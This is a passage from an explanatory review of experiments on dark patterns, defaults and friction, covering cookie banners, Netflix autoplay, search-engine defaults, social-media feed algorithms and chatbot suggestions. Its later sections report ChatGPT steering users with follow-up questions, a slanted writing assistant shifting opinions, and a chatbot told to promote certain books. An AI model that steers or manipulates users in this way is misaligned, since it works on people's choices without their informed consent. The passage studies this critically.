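Assuming the designs did not put off anyone who wanted the plan, about one in six people who would otherwise have refused accepted it under the mild version, and about one in three did under the aggressive version. The figures also imply that roughly 12% of the aggressive group dropped out, compared with about 4% of the mild group. Those people refused by leaving, which is easy in a survey but harder on a service that someone needs for work or for keeping in touch with friends.

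The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one more than doubled sign-ups without making people noticeably angrier. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to prefer mild pressure, and complaints would be a poor guide to how well that pressure works.

Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild design. This matters for regulation because a design that looks harmless to a lawyer or an engineer may work much better on other people. But later research on who is vulnerable is mixed. Some studies have found no link between education and the ability to recognise a dark pattern, though recognising one is different from resisting it.

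The first experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the extra effort of refusing. In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it harder to refuse were particularly effective. The design of the offer affected people's choices more than the price did, so they were not simply weighing whether the plan was worth the money.

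Hidden information and trick questions can make people accept something without realising it, whereas obstruction leaves them aware but wears them down. The 42% figure therefore does not estimate the effect of friction alone. Of the three, obstruction is the closest to the effort of overriding an unwanted suggestion, and it is the kind of design at issue in the American case over cancelling Amazon Prime.

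### People who know what they want

Some participants who signed up under pressure might have come to like the plan after reading about identity theft, so their sign-ups were not necessarily mistakes. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a goal. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how they built a convincing imitation of a video-streaming site, with real film titles and artwork, and recruited more than 1,700 people to sign up for it. Signing up involved six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised advertising. The researchers told half the participants to choose the most private setting every time, and the other half to choose as they normally would.

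Some participants saw an ordinary interface. Others had to make extra clicks to protect their privacy, found a less private option already selected, saw the important information displayed less prominently, or were repeatedly asked to reconsider a private choice. These designs led people to give up more privacy, even in the group told to protect it.

For that group, every less private choice was an error by a standard the researchers had set in advance. The result also helps to separate the causes of default effects, because someone told to choose privacy has little reason to read a preselected option as good advice. Implied endorsement therefore cannot easily explain why the default still worked, and effort, inattention and confusion are more likely explanations. However, the instructions could not make participants care about the outcome. People protecting their own data on a real service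 might try harder, or might give up sooner because nobody had asked them to persist.

The designs affected people of all ages, incomes and levels of education. Kugler and colleagues also provide the first published evidence that nagging works by itself. Agreeing usually ends the requests, but refusing does not. If, for example, each request persuaded 5% of the people still refusing, about 40% would have agreed after ten requests. Later requests would probably persuade fewer, since people who have refused nine times tend to be the most determined. Even so, an experiment with one prompt could badly underestimate the effect of a chatbot or app that keeps asking.

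Far more people refused when the way to do so was clearly visible. A large majority of those who saw an option to stop the site from selling their personal information used it, and a substantial minority did so despite the dark patterns.

### One more click on a cookie banner

Cookie banners ask people to let a website store data in their browser, often so that companies can track them for advertising. Researchers can move the "reject" button to a second page without changing what the site is asking for, so banners are a good way to test how making refusal harder affects people's choices.

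*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 participants on making consent banners harder to refuse. Removing the refusal button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on the next page. The increase is close to the average effect of switching a default. With so few participants, the exact figure may not hold for other users or banners.

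*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a more recent and more realistic test, in which a browser extension showed people randomly chosen versions of cookie banners. When the banner gave all the options equal prominence, people accepted all cookies 62% of the time on assigned websites and 55% of the time on websites they chose themselves. The difference is a reason for caution about experiments that use assigned tasks, because people may be more careless with those than with their own browsing.

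Even without any pressure, people accepted tracking more than half of the time, so a high consent rate is weak evidence that a banner manipulates people. With the neutral banner, about 54% of participants made different choices on different sites, and these participants were more willing to accept cookies from sites they knew. Putting options behind extra clicks moved people strongly towards the options that were still easy to reach, and had much larger effects than the other manipulative designs in the experiment.

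*Designing Consent* also found that many people closed the banner without choosing anything. People's choices showed no clear signs of fatigue after repeated banners, but they became more likely to close the banners over time. Either the website or the law has to set a default for whether closing the banner counts as consent, and the user may never have considered that default.

Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people set their preferences once in the browser would improve their welfare 150% more than banning manipulative banners. A ban would make each refusal easier but still leave people with a decision on every new site, while a browser setting would spare them most of those decisions. The estimate depends on inferring what people want from their choices, which is difficult when the design influences those choices.

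Few of these experiments asked people afterwards whether they were happy with their choice. An earlier experiment on consent dialogs did. It found that people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group and were less able to remember what they had chosen. When the researchers reminded them, they regretted their choice more often and considered the dialog more deceptive. Such regret is more direct evidence of harm than a consent rate. The experiment also suggests that regret is easy to miss, because people who cannot remember what they agreed to have no reason to complain until someone tells them.

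### The missing experiments on AI suggestions

Very few experiments seem to have varied how hard it is to reject or edit an AI suggestion. Researchers have varied what an assistant suggests, whether the suggestion carries a warning and whether people see it at all. In the experiments on slanted autocomplete, for example, participants could ignore the suggested text by continuing to type. They would probably have accepted more of it if refusing had taken more effort, but the experiments can't show whether their opinions would also have shifted further.

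Some work has instead made AI advice harder to accept. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave bad advice. In some versions, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for its answer, or click to ask for it. People were less likely to follow bad advice with these obstacles than when the AI's answer and an explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. A company that tests features by satisfaction or acceptance would therefore tend to remove such obstacles.

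Making refusal harder could have a smaller or larger effect with AI suggestions than with cookie banners. The effect could be smaller because people may care more about a message to a friend than about cookies, and put up with an extra tap to get it right. It could be larger because a suggested reply finishes what people are doing, while a cookie banner interrupts it, so refusing the reply means giving up a convenience as well as making an effort. People can also edit an AI draft, which they can't do with a banner, but someone might send the draft unchanged because changing three words takes longer.

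A useful experiment would show everyone the same suggestions and randomly vary the number of taps needed to dismiss or edit them. Another group would face extra taps to accept, to separate the effect of friction from that of persuasion. The researchers would then let people freely undo their choices and ask about regret a few days later. They would repeat the whole procedure for several weeks, since most existing experiments cover one decision or one sitting. If an extra tap to dismiss or edit raised acceptance from 50% to 60%, the basic comparison would need only about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

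Google could run a simple experiment in Messages by randomly assigning new users to start with either instant sending or "Tap to draft". This would show how many suggested replies people change when they can edit them before sending. A follow-up a month later could show whether their writing had changed.

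## Field experiments with feeds, autoplay and search defaults

In a field experiment, researchers change a product for some randomly chosen users, leave it unchanged for others, and compare the two groups. The trial of reply settings that Google could run in Messages would be an example. People use their own accounts for their own reasons, often for weeks. Nobody sets a topic or a minimum length for what they write, and they live with the results of what they do.

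Randomising also solves a problem with ordinary usage records. People who have switched off autoplay may watch less than others, but perhaps they switched it off because they already wanted to watch less. If researchers assign autoplay at random, that explanation no longer applies. But changing one feature of a real product can change several things at once. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the topics, authors and tone of the posts, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

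### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

Autoplay is a simpler case. When a Netflix episode reaches its closing credits, a button for the next one appears. Autoplay, which is on by default, starts the next episode after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. Turning autoplay off changes the next episode from a default to a suggestion, because the viewer then has to press the button to start it.

For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers at the University of Chicago randomly assigned 38 American Netflix users to switch autoplay off and 38 to keep it on. The experiment lasted 10 to 17 days per person in the summer of 2023, and a browser extension checked the autoplay setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, as privacy laws allow, and gave them to the researchers, who compared viewing during the experiment with the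 previous six months. The records covered all devices, including the smart TVs that 92% of participants used.

People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Their average pause between videos within a session was 24 seconds longer. The time between sessions did not change detectably, so people seem to have stopped earlier but come back just as often.

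Viewing rose in both groups during the experiment, probably because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes a day less in the group without autoplay. The control group must therefore have added more than 21 minutes. Participants had watched about 50 minutes a day before the experiment, so if the control group started near that average, it ended above 70 minutes and the reduction was less than 30%. The result for sessions is clearer because their length stayed about the same in the control group. Sessions had averaged 56 minutes across all participants, and they became shorter without autoplay.

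To judge whether chance could explain the differences, the researchers compared each group's average with the same people's averages over 164 earlier periods of equal length. These periods overlap heavily. Six months contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the evidence is weaker than 164 comparisons would suggest.

The records also include everything Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep or as background noise. Without autoplay, the video stops at the end of the episode if the viewer is asleep, so part of the 21 minutes may be video that nobody saw.

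It is unclear how much of the extra viewing was unwanted. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% were reluctant to let videos play automatically, though all participants had autoplay on. Netflix lets people change the setting only in a browser, and many users may not know that it exists. After trying Netflix without autoplay, about half of the group planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant found it easier to keep count of episodes when they had to reach for the remote after each one. The sample excluded anyone who had previously switched autoplay off, so it probably missed the people who disliked it most.

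Better suggestions can also increase viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix users received recommendations from an algorithm with about two months of improvements. The improvements increased viewing days, meaning days on which people played something, by 0.21%, or about one extra day in 480. The effect held steady or grew during the experiment. According to a separate estimate from an economic model, returning to the main recommendation method of ten years ago would reduce viewing days by 4%, about 20 times the change in the experiment.

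These figures do not show whether autoplay or recommendations matter more, because one study measured minutes and the other days. A company can detect a gain of 0.21% and keep adding similar gains, while an outside study of 76 volunteers can detect only large effects.

### Why Google users stay with Google

The Netflix experiment measured the effect of a default but could not fully explain it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find out why people keep using the search engine that comes with their browser. Some may never think about changing it, while others may find changing it too much trouble, wrongly believe that the rival is worse, or prefer the default.

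The researchers recruited US desktop users in March and April 2024 through a company that pays people to take surveys. A browser extension recorded their searches until two months after the first survey, and 1,461 people kept it installed to the end. Of these, 96% had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups, including the four in the table.

| Group | Treatment | Bing's share of searches near the end |
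|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Information about browser bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice (149) | Had to say which engine they wanted as their default, and received help setting it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial (385) | Offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, followed by an active choice | 22% |
| Changed default (136) | Offer of $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | About 40% |

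The shares include people who turned down the money. Active choice addresses both inattention and effort, because people have to decide and the researchers help them switch. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, so neither forgetting nor effort explains why nearly everyone else had stayed with Google.

In the paid trial, people used Bing before they made the same choice. Of those who switched for $10, 33% kept Bing after the payments ended. People who accepted the $10 offer also rated Bing's overall quality relative to Google's about half a point higher than before on a five-point scale, closing about a third of the original gap. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing because they had never used it much.

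Nobody asked people in the changed-default group to choose again. Bing's share fell from 73% during the two paid days to 50% after a week, and levelled off at about 40% after four weeks. When the researchers asked people still using Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

The gap between 40% and 22% suggests that inattention has a large effect, but the two offers differed in appeal. In the changed-default group, 81% accepted $10 for two days, while 58% of Google users switched when the same payment required two weeks. Among people who took up the offers, Bing's final share was 46% after the changed default and 35% after the paid trial, a smaller gap of 11 points. The two-day offer probably attracted people who liked Bing less, so inattention may account for more than those 11 points.

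Allcott and colleagues express these causes in one formula. The share of people who leave their default is:

(1 − φ) × S(Δq − σ(1 − δ))

φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the choice. Δq is how much better or worse people believe the rival to be, and σ is the one-off burden of switching, which the factor 1 − δ spreads over future use. S gives the share of attentive people who would choose the rival at a given level of perceived advantage. Active choice sets φ and σ to zero but leaves Δq unchanged. A trial replaces people's earlier belief about Δq with experience of the rival.

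The researchers estimate from the experiment that 34% of users never pay attention and that the switching cost is negligible. In their model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having used it for two weeks. The difference is only 21 cents, but many people are close to indifferent, so a small change in opinion changes which search engine many of them choose. During the trial, an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, while an offer of $25 raised it only to 74%.

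Goldin and Reck's model combines everything that keeps people on a default into one cost, c. The search experiment shows why it helps to separate the causes. Switching took Google users almost no effort, and most stayed because they preferred Google, some strongly. But a minority had stayed because they hadn't used Bing enough to learn that they would like it. Asking those people which search engine they want doesn't help if they have tried only one.

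The remedies therefore have quite different effects in the researchers' simulations of the American desktop market. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with an engine they liked much less. Making Bing the default at first and having the browser ask people to choose later would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

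The team also tested how much the order of results matters. For some people who took $10 to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. Position and content both affected which links people clicked. Those links had an average original rank of about 5, compared with 1.6 in the normal order. On a page of ten results, the average would have stayed at 1.6 if people had chosen the same links as before, and risen to about 9.4 if they had clicked the same positions.

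People who saw the reversed results rated Bing lower, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. The true drop could have been as large as 9 points. Still, people can notice that a service has become worse and keep using it, so continued use is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

These participants take surveys for money and may be easier to sway with a dollar than most people. The experiment also covered only desktop browsers, and changing the default may be harder on a phone.

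### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

A social media feed is a series of suggestions, and its order works like a default because people who just scroll see whatever the platform put first. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results over three months.

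People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they spent some of that time on competitors instead, with about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole study. On Facebook, the share of content in their feeds from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half.

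There was no significant change in participants' political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). The study had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

Other experiments in the same project also changed what people saw without measurably changing their politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that reduced posts from sources sharing the user's political leaning. Iyer puts the reduction at about a third and reports no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another experiment removed reshared posts. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* explains that this cut the political news people saw by more than half. They knew less about the news afterwards, but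 their polarisation did not change significantly.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In their experiment, Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it. Introducing it to people who had not been using it may have a different effect, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group were assigned to the other feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of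 both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with just under 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or which party people supported.

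Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. A full reversal of the effect of turning it on would have moved views 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 in the conservative direction, and the sample was large enough that the margin of error excludes a full reversal.

To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. It was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and about 3% more likely to show liberal ones. Some people who switched to the algorithm then began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to the chronological feed. Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of using it therefore still follows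 many of the accounts it recommended.

The researchers could check part of this explanation. A chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows, so it separates the effect of those choices from the effect of the ranking. At the end of the experiment, the researchers collected the chronological feeds that some participants saw or would have seen. Among people who had started without the algorithm, those who switched to it had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in these feeds than those who did not. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

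The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 participants who started with the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the rest, a difference of about ten people. The experiment also did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so it did not directly test whether the new opinions lasted.

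The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, since it was not the default. On average, they were older, more educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but it cannot account for unmeasured traits. For example, people who want to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when it changes. Results from this group may therefore not show how the algorithm affects a new user who accepts the default.

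### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that left X's algorithm in place but changed the position of one kind of post. *Science* later published the study. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

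The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, which reduced that group's exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of a random group, which raised that group's exposure by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effect sound large, partly because the national trend is slow. The effect of reducing exposure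 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

The two experiments changed feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

Changes in emotion faded sooner. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry and sad, and people shown more reported feeling angrier and sadder. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion.

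Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reposts. All the differences were in the direction that would worry a company, with slightly less activity when hostile posts moved down, so there may be a loss of engagement too small for this study to detect. Even so, a platform could apparently make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement.

### Why time changes more easily than opinions

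Netflix viewers and Facebook users changed how they spent their time when the design changed, while political attitudes often stayed the same. This is partly because autoplay directly affects each decision about whether to watch another episode, while a person's view of a political party comes from years of news, conversations and elections, only some of which reach them through a feed. Very little of what people saw on Facebook was explicitly about politics, so even a large change to the feed changed only a small part of their political information.

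Changing one person's feed does not change the feeds of the people around them. Iyer notes that friends of participants in the Meta experiment still had ranked feeds and passed on posts they had found there. Effects on time spent are also easier to measure than effects on attitudes, because platforms log time to the second, while attitude surveys are noisy.

Opinions are not always harder to change than behaviour. Piccardi and colleagues changed users' feelings without detectably changing time spent, because they moved posts in the feed that bore directly on those feelings. A chronological feed is a much less focused treatment. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, so the effects on attitudes could have cancelled out.

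Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed people's views on recent events, such as the Trump investigations, but not which party they supported. The effect of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks was smaller than the roughly 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found after one session with a slanted writing assistant. But that assistant favoured one side of a single question, and participants gave their opinions right after the task. Gauthier and colleagues asked about topics in the news, and their participants had many other sources of information.

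A small effect on each user could also be part of a larger effect on everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than after reading tweets from a chronological timeline. According to the study, ranking can also influence what people post. If hostile posts get more attention, some users will write more of them. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers cannot measure this change in posting, since everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm.

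### Habits and effects that last

The paid trial of Bing also shows that a change in behaviour can last after the reason for it is gone. Among people who completed the trial, Bing had 38% of searches in the week after the payments stopped and 35% in the last week of the experiment, so most of the effect that outlasted the payments was still there about six weeks later.

Habit and learning are both possible reasons people stayed with Bing. When Allcott and colleagues asked them why, 57% said they had got used to it and 66% said it was better than expected (they could choose both). The experiment can't fully separate the two, because either would make someone prefer Bing after two weeks. The distinction matters for judging whether people are better off, since those who learned that Bing suits them have corrected a mistake, but those who merely got used to it might have been just as happy with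 Google.

Some effects last because of what is stored in an account. A user who turns off X's algorithmic feed but still follows the accounts it recommended will keep seeing their posts, even if the user's tastes have not changed. In the search experiment, people who forgot to switch back to Google kept using Bing without preferring it. Resetting the settings or the list of followed accounts could undo these effects, but it would do much less if people had come to want what the system offered.

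The Netflix study shows how habit can benefit the platform. One participant planned to turn autoplay back on because "I like putting things back like they were". The study ended before the researchers could see whether participants turned it back on, or whether those who left it off kept watching less.

Habit is different from a lack of self-control. A viewer may be used to autoplay and content with it, or may want to stop after two episodes and regularly fail. To tell these viewers apart, researchers could offer them a limit on their future viewing that would be hard to remove in the moment. Someone who expects to stop as planned has little reason to accept, so the number who do would give a rough estimate of how many know they have trouble stopping. This estimate would miss people who overestimate their willpower.

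### Who takes part, and who controls the platform

Apart from the test of Netflix's improved recommendations, these experiments relied on volunteers. According to Iyer, only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation to the project's resharing experiment took part. For the study of X, the survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 people to get 4,965 participants. Random assignment allows a fair comparison within such a group, but the group may not be typical, because people who agree to let researchers record their searches or feeds may be less worried about manipulation than most, or more curious about it.

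The experiments with volunteers were also short, although people use these services for years. They ranged from about ten days for Netflix autoplay and the X reranking study to three months for the Meta feed experiment. None followed people from their first day on a platform, when they have no settled habits and follow few accounts. The results from X suggest that an algorithm could matter most at that stage.

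Researchers who work with a platform can change the product and reach large samples, but the company has a say in what they study. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the Meta project asked to assess its independence, called the studies rigorous but said "Meta set the agenda". The experiments covered features that Meta agreed to change, at a time when the company was under close public scrutiny.

Outside researchers have found ways to run experiments on platforms they don't control, but each method has limits. Gauthier and colleagues used an existing setting on X, so they could compare only the two feeds X offered. They also relied mostly on participants' reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The Netflix study depended on viewing records that the company must provide on request, and on a setting it had added only in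 2020. Piccardi and colleagues could reorder posts as they liked, but their extension worked only in desktop browsers, so they had to ask participants not to use X's mobile app during the experiment.

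## Chat logs, browsing records and audits of deployed systems

The field experiments with volunteers lasted three months at most, but records of ordinary use can cover years. Chat logs and browsing records show what people did after a suggestion appeared, but not what they would have done without it. Audits, in which researchers use a product and note what it does, can show how common a design is. Neither the records nor the audits show by themselves that a design harms anyone.

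### Follow-up suggestions in ChatGPT

European law lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and for ChatGPT users this includes their past conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who each received $5 for donating them. Every donor had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The roughly 138,000 conversations go back to December 2022, so people wrote most of them without expecting researchers to read them.

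The researchers counted an answer as steering whenever ChatGPT ended it with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They then used GPT-4o to classify, from each answer and the user's next message, whether the user had gone along with it. Users followed ChatGPT's steering in 18.3% of turns (a turn is one message and the answer to it). In another 24.6%, ChatGPT tried to steer and the user did not follow, and in 57.1% it did not try. Users therefore followed about 43% of the attempts.

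Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations. The share later rose to almost 50%.

This definition of steering is broad. If someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe and it asks about allergies, answering counts as following its lead, and so does accepting a shopping list the user didn't request. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts chatbots' questions more finely, into requests for missing details, prompts that keep a conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?", and questions that invite users to explore or reflect. In four public collections of conversations, 17% to 28% of the questions invited exploration or reflection. Sorting the donated histories in the same way would show how much of the rise came from offers unrelated to completing the user's request.

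The labels are also imperfect, as GPT-4o agreed with human judgment on 75% of the 262 turns checked. A conversation counts if any of its turns does, so labelling errors and longer conversations can both raise the figure. If users followed a suggestion in 5% of turns, 19% of four-turn conversations would contain such a turn, compared with 46% of twelve-turn conversations.

Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering leads to longer conversations. But following a suggestion itself adds a turn, and a longer conversation gives ChatGPT more chances to make suggestions. The researchers also found that users revealed personal data in about 60% of the conversations where they followed a suggestion, and in about 40% of those where they only declined suggestions. The study's definition of following probably also explains part of this gap, since it includes answering a request for information.

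People followed suggestions more often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion (42.3% of conversations) than when they treated it as an adviser (25.3%). This may be because people who want company have more reason to keep talking than people who want advice, who may leave once they have it.

### Why the rise does not prove that people changed

The timing points to a change in ChatGPT, because a new model can start making more suggestions overnight and people usually change more slowly. But OpenAI did not assign GPT-4o to a random half of the donors. The donors were also bringing ChatGPT a wider range of topics, and more of their conversations were about health.

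Even if GPT-4o caused the whole rise, users may have been no more willing to follow suggestions than before. If a chatbot makes twice as many suggestions and users accept the same proportion, they will follow twice as many. To show that users had become more compliant, researchers would have to compare acceptance rates for similar suggestions before and after the release. The sample of donors also excludes anyone who found the suggestions annoying and quit ChatGPT before reaching 100 conversations.

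New users can change a group's average as well. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. On measures such as message complexity, the change across the whole service was about three times as large as the change within individual users. Most of the trend came from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from people who had joined earlier. The later months of the donated histories may likewise include people who had not yet started using ChatGPT in 2023. Comparing only people active both before and after GPT-4o would remove this problem.

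People may also form habits too early for such a comparison to detect. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that users' ways of writing to a chatbot settled quickly and then stayed stable. If responses to suggestions settle as quickly, the best time to test the suggestions' effect would be a person's first few conversations.

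### What counts as accepting a suggestion

Chatbot users rarely say that they accept a proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines 395 proposals in *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them and accepted another 2% in part. They went along with 41% without saying so, ignored 24%, and revised or rejected about a quarter. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users and a lot of automated traffic, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.

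A user may go along with a proposal because they like it or because they did not think of it as a choice. The same ambiguity arises in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which covers about 369,000 user replies to chatbots' factual claims and recommendations. Users questioned or disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.7% of these replies. The paper labels the rest "accepting", but this means only that the user carried on. The label would cover both someone who checked a recommendation on another website and returned satisfied and someone who never gave it a thought.

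Users often had to leave the chat to check an answer's claims. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. Users may have seen more links than these records contain, because exporting or sharing a conversation may have removed some.

### From the chatbot's answer to the product page

Browsing records can show where people go when they leave the chat. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel of consumers who agreed to share the web pages they visited and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The main data cover visits to twenty large online retailers between July and October 2026.

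Iannelli and Ai focused on answers in which the chatbot, not the user, first mentioned a shop, and on users who had not visited that shop's website in the previous week. Of the answers that named a specific product, 2.07% led to a visit to the product's page within a day. The rate for the same people in comparable periods two, three and four weeks earlier was 0.02%.

The rise is about a hundredfold, mostly because the baseline is small. Few people look at a particular running watch on a given day, and someone who wants a watch this week was probably not shopping for one three weeks ago. About 98% of answers did not lead to a visit to the named product within a day.

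Another figure from the study is much higher because it excludes people who opened no product page at the shop. Only 4.7% of answers led to such a page, and on 44% of the days when this happened, people viewed a product from their own answer. To find out how many would have viewed it anyway, Iannelli and Ai paired each answer with one given to somebody else. Both answers named the same shop in the same month and responded to the same kind of request, in the same country and product category. Only 1.5% of people viewed a product from the other person's answer, so the popularity of certain products cannot explain the 44%.

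People may visit a product after a chat simply because they are busy online at the time. To check this, the researchers looked at other moments when the same person was about equally active, at the same time of day, but had received no answer naming any of the twenty shops. Visits to the product did not rise around those moments. Results were similar in earlier data from February to June 2026, in which 42% viewed a product from their own answer and 1.2% viewed one from the stranger's. The researchers had fixed their plan for the core analyses before obtaining the earlier data, which makes it less likely that they picked a method to suit the result.

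These comparisons cannot rule out that people's own needs led them to the product. Someone who wants a light watch with a long battery life will look at different watches from someone who wants a cheap one, with or without a chatbot. The stranger's answer matches the category but not all these details, so the 1.5% is probably lower than the share who would have found the product by themselves. Iannelli and Ai say that a causal test would randomise which of several suitable products a chatbot names.

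*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. It counted visits to the websites of brands that chatbots had mentioned. Visits were already rising in the days before the mention, partly because chatbots often mention brands that people already use, as in "your Netflix download". The researchers then kept only recommendations to people with no recent sign of interest in the brand. Over the following week, the share searching Google for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points after a passing mention and 0.6 points for brands in the same category that the answer had not named.

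Shops see little of this influence in their own records. In the product study, 89% of visits after a recommendation had no sign of the chatbot's link, and 54% followed a web search. When an answer named a specific product, half of the first visits came within 19 minutes. Many people apparently read the name in the chat and typed it into a search engine, so the shop would have logged an ordinary search visit.

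People still looked at alternatives after the recommendation. They viewed two or more products in 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. Overriding a chatbot's choice is easy on a shop's website, where other products are a click away.

The study has no purchase data, so nobody knows how many of these visits ended in a sale or whether the products suited the buyers. It also doesn't test whether the chatbots favoured anyone. People had asked for advice, and looking at the recommended product is a normal way to use it. In the bookshop experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew which books the chatbot was told to promote.

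Iannelli and Ai do not disclose how many people are in the panel or in any of their analyses, calling the numbers commercially sensitive. Given their margin of error, the rise of 2.0 points could plausibly be between 1.7 and 2.4. A range of that width would fit roughly 6,000 independent answers and 130 visits to named products, but outsiders cannot check this. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which produces reports on how AI affects consumers' behaviour, and the paper includes advice for retailers. The company benefits if retailers believe that chatbots send them many customers whom their own records miss. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent team should repeat the analysis with data that others can inspect.

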